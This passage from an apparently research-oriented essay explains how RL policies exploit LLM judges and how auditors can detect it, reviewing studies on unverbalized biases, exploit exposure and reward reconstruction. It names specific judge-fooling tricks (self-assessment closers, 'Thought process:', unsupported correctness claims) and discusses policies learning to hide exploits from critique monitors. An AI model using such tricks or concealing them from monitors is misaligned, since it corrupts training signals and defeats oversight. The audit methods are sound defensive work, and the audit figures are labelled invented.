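Chance matters too, because training can only reinforce a trick that the policy happens to try. Policies built from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2 as the one built from Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. The exploit that comes to dominate may be the first one that gets a high score, whether or not it is easy to see in a critique.

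So far, the pressure on critiques has been indirect, because the policy's reward depends only on the score. It would become direct if developers had a monitor read the critiques and penalised any response whose critique looked suspicious. The policy could then get more reward by writing responses that lead the judge to produce innocent-looking critiques. The penalty might remove some exploits, but it could also teach the policy to hide others from the monitor.

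### Following the critiques through training

None of these four studies tracks how critiques change as a policy learns an exploit. This would be fairly simple to measure, because the judge usually stays fixed while the policy trains. Any change in the judge's critiques, apart from random variation, must then come from a change in the policy's outputs.

Researchers could save outputs at regular intervals, as Liu and colleagues did to plot their scores, and keep the judge's critique of each one. People who hadn't seen the critiques would label which outputs contain an exploit. For each interval, the researchers could count how many of those outputs had a critique that named the exploit as a fault, named it as a merit, or didn't mention it.

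If the selection argument is right, the share of exploits that critiques name as faults should fall as the reward rises. It would matter more to an auditor whether critiques name the rest as merits or don't mention them. If the share named as merits grew, the critiques would still contain the evidence, as they apparently did for the refusals. If most critiques of exploited outputs didn't mention the exploit, reading more of them would not help.

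## How can an exploited reward be diagnosed if the critique may be wrong?

Critiques that may be wrong are still useful if an auditor treats each stated reason as a hypothesis about what affects the score. For example, if the critiques keep praising an answer's structure, the auditor can remove the structure, have the judge grade the answer again, and see whether the score falls.

### From a suspicion to a test

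Suppose the reward has risen during training and a developer wants to know why. An audit could go like this:

1. Give the same prompts to the policy as it was before training and as it is now. Have the judge grade both sets of responses, and select the prompts on which the reward rose most.
2. Have one person compare the new responses with the old ones, without seeing any critiques, and list what has changed.
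3. Have another person read the critiques, without seeing the responses, and list what the judge now praises more often.
4. Combine the lists. For each feature, write a version of each response that lacks it but is otherwise the same. Also write a version with a neutral edit, which is a change of similar size that shouldn't affect the grade.
5. Have the judge grade the original and both edited versions several times each.
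6. Compare the drop caused by removing the feature with the drop caused by the neutral edit.

The readers work separately because a critique can influence how someone sees a response. A person who has just read that a reply was "a correct refusal" may not ask whether the request called for a refusal. Each list can also include exploits the other misses, since critiques can omit an exploit and a reader of the responses can mistake one for good style. A criterion also belongs on the list if its revealed weight doesn't match the emphasis it gets in the critiques.

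The originals need to be regraded, even though the judge has already graded them, because judges are noisy and some responses had the highest scores partly by luck. Suppose a response would average 7 over many gradings but happened to get a 9, which put it in the sample. Its expected score on the next grading is 7, even if nobody edits it. An auditor who compared the edited version with the old 9 would blame the edit for a two-point drop that it didn't cause.

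Removing a feature can also fail to reveal its effect. If a claim of expert review and a confident closing line are each enough to earn full marks, removing one from a response that has both won't change the score. Adding each one separately to responses that have neither would show that both raise the score.

The results put each feature in one of four cells:

| | Critiques often cite it | Critiques rarely cite it |
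|---|---|---|
| **Changing it moves the score** | Stated driver | Unstated driver |
| **Changing it doesn't move the score** | Cited but idle reason | Neither |

When the critique states what drives the score, the developer has to decide whether the judge should reward it. A preference for accuracy needs no fixing, but if the judge prefers bullet points, the developer should correct the judge and then repeat the edits to check that the preference is gone.

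A feature that drives the score but that the judge doesn't mention needs more attention, because searching the critiques won't reveal it. The developer has to count how often the feature appears in the policy's outputs. If it shouldn't affect the grade, the developer can retrain the judge to ignore it or remove the feature from responses before grading.

If a critique cites a feature that doesn't affect the score, that feature doesn't explain the rise in reward, so there is no point in training the policy to avoid it. But the missing effect is a problem if the feature should affect the score. For example, if the critiques praise accuracy but adding a factual error doesn't lower the score, the policy has no incentive to be accurate.

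The auditor can drop a feature that is neither cited nor influential, provided the test was precise enough. An estimated effect of 0.1 points with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 1.0 doesn't show that a feature has no influence.

### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. During training, a policy's mean reward rises from 5.5 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale. Most of its top-scoring responses now end with a self-assessment, such as "This answer is accurate and covers every part of your question." Only 4% of the critiques mention these closing lines, and most critiques praise the responses for being thorough.

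The auditor takes 100 responses that end this way and makes two edited versions of each, one without the self-assessment and one without a sentence of similar length that only repeats an earlier point. The judge grades every version five times.

| Version | Mean score | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.8 | |
| Self-assessment removed | 6.6 | −1.2 |
| Neutral edit | 7.7 | −0.1 |

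The net effect of the self-assessment is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 points. To find the uncertainty, the auditor calculates a difference for each response:

d = mean score after the neutral edit − mean score after removing the self-assessment.

The 100 differences average 1.1, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error is 2.0/√100 = 0.2, so the 95% confidence interval is 1.1 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.7 to 1.5. The calculation uses 100 differences, not 500 gradings, because five grades of one response don't provide evidence about five different responses.

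The self-assessment is therefore an unstated driver. If the share of responses that include one rose from 5% to 80% during training, the increase could account for about 0.8 points (0.75 × 1.1) of the two-point rise in reward, assuming self-assessments have a similar effect on all responses. The other 1.2 points could come from better answers or from another exploit.

The test shows that the judge rewards self-assessments, but not whether it should. The auditor could ask people who don't know the test's purpose to grade the responses with and without the closing line. If they see no difference in quality, the policy has found an exploit.

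Rereading the critiques of the edited versions would also help. If the judge stops praising thoroughness once the self-assessment is gone, it was probably accepting the policy's own claim to be thorough. The praise in the original critiques would then have been a sign of the exploit, though readers could not have recognized it without the edit.

### Automating the search

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated a similar procedure for models that make yes-or-no decisions. They looked for "unverbalized biases", features that change a model's decisions without appearing as a justification in its reasoning. These correspond to the unstated drivers in the table.

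Their pipeline groups a task's inputs by similarity and shows 30 of them, without the decisions, to a language model, which proposes features that might influence a decision. A second model then writes paired versions of each input that differ in one proposed feature, and a third checks a sample of the pairs for other differences that could affect the decision. The model under study makes a decision on both versions and explains its reasoning.

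Only pairs with different decisions give evidence of an effect. If the model approves b pairs only with the feature and c pairs only without it, McNemar's test uses the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, b is 60 and c is 30. The statistic is 900/90 = 10, and a value that large would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time. That would be convincing if only one feature were tested, but an auditor who tests 100 should expect some striking results by chance. The pipeline therefore divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features, which gives 0.05% here, so this feature would fail. The pipeline also tests in stages and stops early when a result is already clear or is very unlikely to become significant, which cut the total cost by about a third.

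A separate filter drops any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, or in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The label experiments with judges didn't report this second rate.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students, with between 1,336 and 2,500 inputs per task. The pipeline reported 52 unverbalized biases, which changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Many of these overlap. In hiring, for example, six of them came from different ways of varying gender.

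All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial biases favoured applicants from minority groups. Earlier researchers had manually found similar biases in the hiring data. The pipeline also found biases they hadn't looked for, including a preference for Spanish speakers in hiring and for formal writing in loan applications.

A model's reasoning can adapt to a feature it doesn't cite. In one pair of loan applications, the applicant was a janitor who earned $156,564 a year. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing an income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing "a strong income level". Across all the applications tested, specifying a minority ethnicity raised approvals by six points, and the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where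 the decision flipped.

The researchers also checked whether the pipeline could find biases they had planted. They told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and either to hide the preference or to state it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly filtered out all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because the model that checked for mentions of the bias wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as one.

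Another of their experiments shows how editing the input can reveal an influence that reading the reasoning misses. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions as a radical Republican, which raised its rate of agreement with the statements by 32 points. It mentioned the role in 48% of the relevant responses. When they also told it to hide the role, the shift was 39 points and the mentions disappeared. Comparing answers with and without the role still showed its effect.

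The whole study cost about $5,043 in model fees, or $97 per reported bias. By Arcuschin and colleagues' estimates, testing one model on a new task with 1,000 inputs and 100 features would cost between $90 and $550. Coverage is a bigger limitation than cost, because the pipeline can't find a feature that hasn't been proposed, and a single run can miss real effects. In five runs on the same loan task, it found a gender bias every time but a bias towards minority applicants only twice.

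### Edits that change more than one feature

Removing a closing sentence is easy, but many other features are hard to change alone. An edit that also changes something else can make a feature appear to affect the score when it doesn't.

The model that checked the edits rejected 42% of the proposed features across the three tasks, and 65% in hiring. Résumé length was one of the worst cases, with only 10% of the pairs of longer and shorter résumés accepted. The editing model lengthened résumés by adding new responsibilities and achievements, and shortened them by deleting existing ones, so a preference for the longer version could have been a preference for the better-qualified candidate.

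It also rejected a test of school prestige. The edits replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a community college associate degree, which changed the degree level as well as the school.

Length is one of the first features an auditor would want to test in a judge, but it is hard to change without also changing the answer's quality. Cutting an answer usually removes information, and padding it with repetition adds a fault that a good judge should notice. The auditor can change the length in several ways, such as deleting repetition, deleting examples and tightening sentences. If these edits affect the score differently, the judge is probably responding to the content. If the score follows the word count each time, length is a better explanation.

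A human rater came within one point of the checker's ratings, on a five-point scale, for only 80% of the pairs, so the checker probably missed some bad edits too.

The pipeline also has no neutral edits, and one of the paper's side experiments suggests it needs them. The researchers took nine features from the hiring task, generated three new sets of edits for each, and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. All nine features raised the acceptance rate in all three sets. The average rise was 1.6 points for the four features the pipeline had flagged as biases and 2.0 points for the other five. Some of the unflagged features, such as a willingness to relocate, are good reasons to interview someone, so an increase makes sense. But editing itself might also raise acceptance slightly, whatever the feature. Without neutral edits, it is hard to know how much of a two-point rise comes from the feature.

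### What would have to change for judges

The pipeline needs several changes before an auditor can use it on a judge. The edits would have to change the response under review, not the user's request. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, a tool called BiasScope already edits responses to test judges, but it starts from a list of known biases such as length, position and authority. An audit of a trained policy also needs to find habits that aren't on any list. The auditor should therefore give the model that proposes features high-scoring responses alongside earlier ones, then test those features on responses the model hasn't seen.

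Scores also need a different statistical test. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that any relevant measurement can replace the yes-or-no decision. For scores, the paired differences from the invented audit would work. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline collects one response per version, but a noisy judge should grade each version several times. If the judge picks between two responses, its choice is still a yes-or-no outcome, but the auditor should present the responses in both orders.

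The citation filter needs the biggest change. It was designed to find hidden biases, so it discards features that a model often cites. In university admissions, its first stage alone removed about 80% of the features. An auditor looking for reward hacking would want to keep frequently cited features, because a policy can exploit a preference for bullet points whether or not the judge mentions it. The auditor should instead use the citation rate to decide which column of the table a feature belongs in.

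The filter also counts a dismissal as a citation. When Grok 4.1 Fast called an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting", the pipeline treated the background as a reason the model had cited. For a judge's critiques, dismissals and citations should be separate categories, because a critique misleads the reader more by dismissing a feature that affects the score than by not mentioning it.

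### Predicting the exploit before training

These tests usually start after a policy has begun to exploit its judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tried to predict the exploit before training. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with reference answers and accepted or rejected them. They studied 14 types of response known to fool such judges, including a lone "{", the phrase "Thought process:", and a claim, with no working shown, that the answer is correct.

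Their prediction relies on the fact that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. They call the expected number of rewards per training step the trick's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR.

N is the number of responses per training step, which was 256. The propensity, p, is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the trick. FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. These are the figures for two tricks in one run:

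| Trick | Share of responses (p) | Judge accepts (FPR) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that an advanced method confirms the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Claims that known theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The judge accepted the second trick more readily, but the policy used the first more than three times as often. The first trick had the higher exposure, and the policy had begun exploiting it by step 60.

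The tricks appeared in only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses, too few for the policy to learn them during these short runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on correct answers, some of which they had replaced with tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares between runs so that a trick's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

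They then ran 33 training runs with seven judges, which gave 462 combinations of a run and a trick. They counted a trick as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers using it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened 14 times, in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first trick exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the tricks by false-positive rate alone would have identified the first one in six runs, and ranking them by propensity alone in two.

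On the 24 runs in the main analysis, exposure separated exploited tricks from the others with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. The judge's general accuracy did not help predict exploitation. On hard problems, policies exploited one judge in all three runs and another in one of three, although the first judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

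Lyu and colleagues also recorded some predictions before training. In six new runs, they fine-tuned the policy on only two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. In four other runs, where a rule rejected one of the tricks, exposure was right in three.

Those four runs suggest that a developer who fixes one exploit and resumes training may soon face another. In two of them, the rule blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy found another one only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. A developer who strips out self-assessments should therefore run the audit again after further training.

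Auditors should also include difficult prompts in their samples. Exploitation developed in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. When a problem is hard, most of the other responses in the group earn no reward, so an accepted trick gets a larger advantage. That advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

Checking exposure takes little compute compared with training. The researchers estimated each trick's frequency from 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run, and had each judge grade every trick on 471 problems. The whole study took about 242 GPU hours.

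However, the method covers only tricks that someone has already listed, and it predicts only which one takes hold first. In six runs, another trick took hold later, and the judge always accepted that trick more often than the first. The evidence also comes from a single small policy and from judges that check mathematical answers. Newer judges may rarely accept these tricks. When Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, it accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected every other trick on the list. Testing such a judge on this list would reveal little about the mistakes it does make.

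For judges that give scores, an auditor could multiply a feature's frequency in the starting policy's outputs by its net effect on the score. This is a natural extension of exposure, but the study doesn't test it.

### Methods that don't use the critique

*IR³* tries to work out what a policy's training rewarded from how its behaviour changed. It trains a network to score responses. For each prompt, the network sees one response from the trained policy and several from the policy before training, and learns to give the trained policy's response the highest score. If R_i is its score for response i, the probability that this response came from the trained policy is

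exp(R_i) / Σ exp(R_j), summed over all the responses shown.

A second network splits these scores into features, which a language model describes. The method flags features that add unusually large amounts to the scores of known examples of reward hacking. In one test, the policy had learned to write long answers, and the flagged features included restating points, adding unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

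In tests where the researchers knew the real reward, the reconstructed scores had an average rank correlation of 0.865 with it. The flagged features also distinguished hacked responses from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. But the method works only after training, and it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already have recognised the exploit.

Different rewards can also explain the same change in behaviour. If a policy picked up a phrase by chance, the reconstructed reward could favour that phrase even if it never raised the judge's score. The features that the reconstructed reward favours are therefore best tested with counterfactual edits, which can show whether the judge rewards them too.

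Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, looks inside the reward model. The software is for scalar reward models, which calculate their score as

r = w · h + b,

where h is the model's final list of activations, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Because h is a sum of contributions from the model's components, the software can calculate how much each component adds to the score. A generative judge has no such formula, so the software can't analyse it directly.

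Nadaf's main result is that, in two reward models, components with large calculated contributions to the score didn't tend to have large effects on it when he replaced their activations with those from a different answer. This is a reason to be cautious about this kind of analysis, although the average rank correlations between contribution and effect (−0.26 and −0.03) come from only three pairs of answers per model. In one example, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Replacing those of a component in the first layer changed the score by about 30 points.

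Nadaf needed about 30 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, to replace the activations of all 64 components for a single pair of answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which developers of commercial models rarely provide. Even a clear result identifies only a component of the network, so an auditor would still have to find out which feature of the response that component reacts to.
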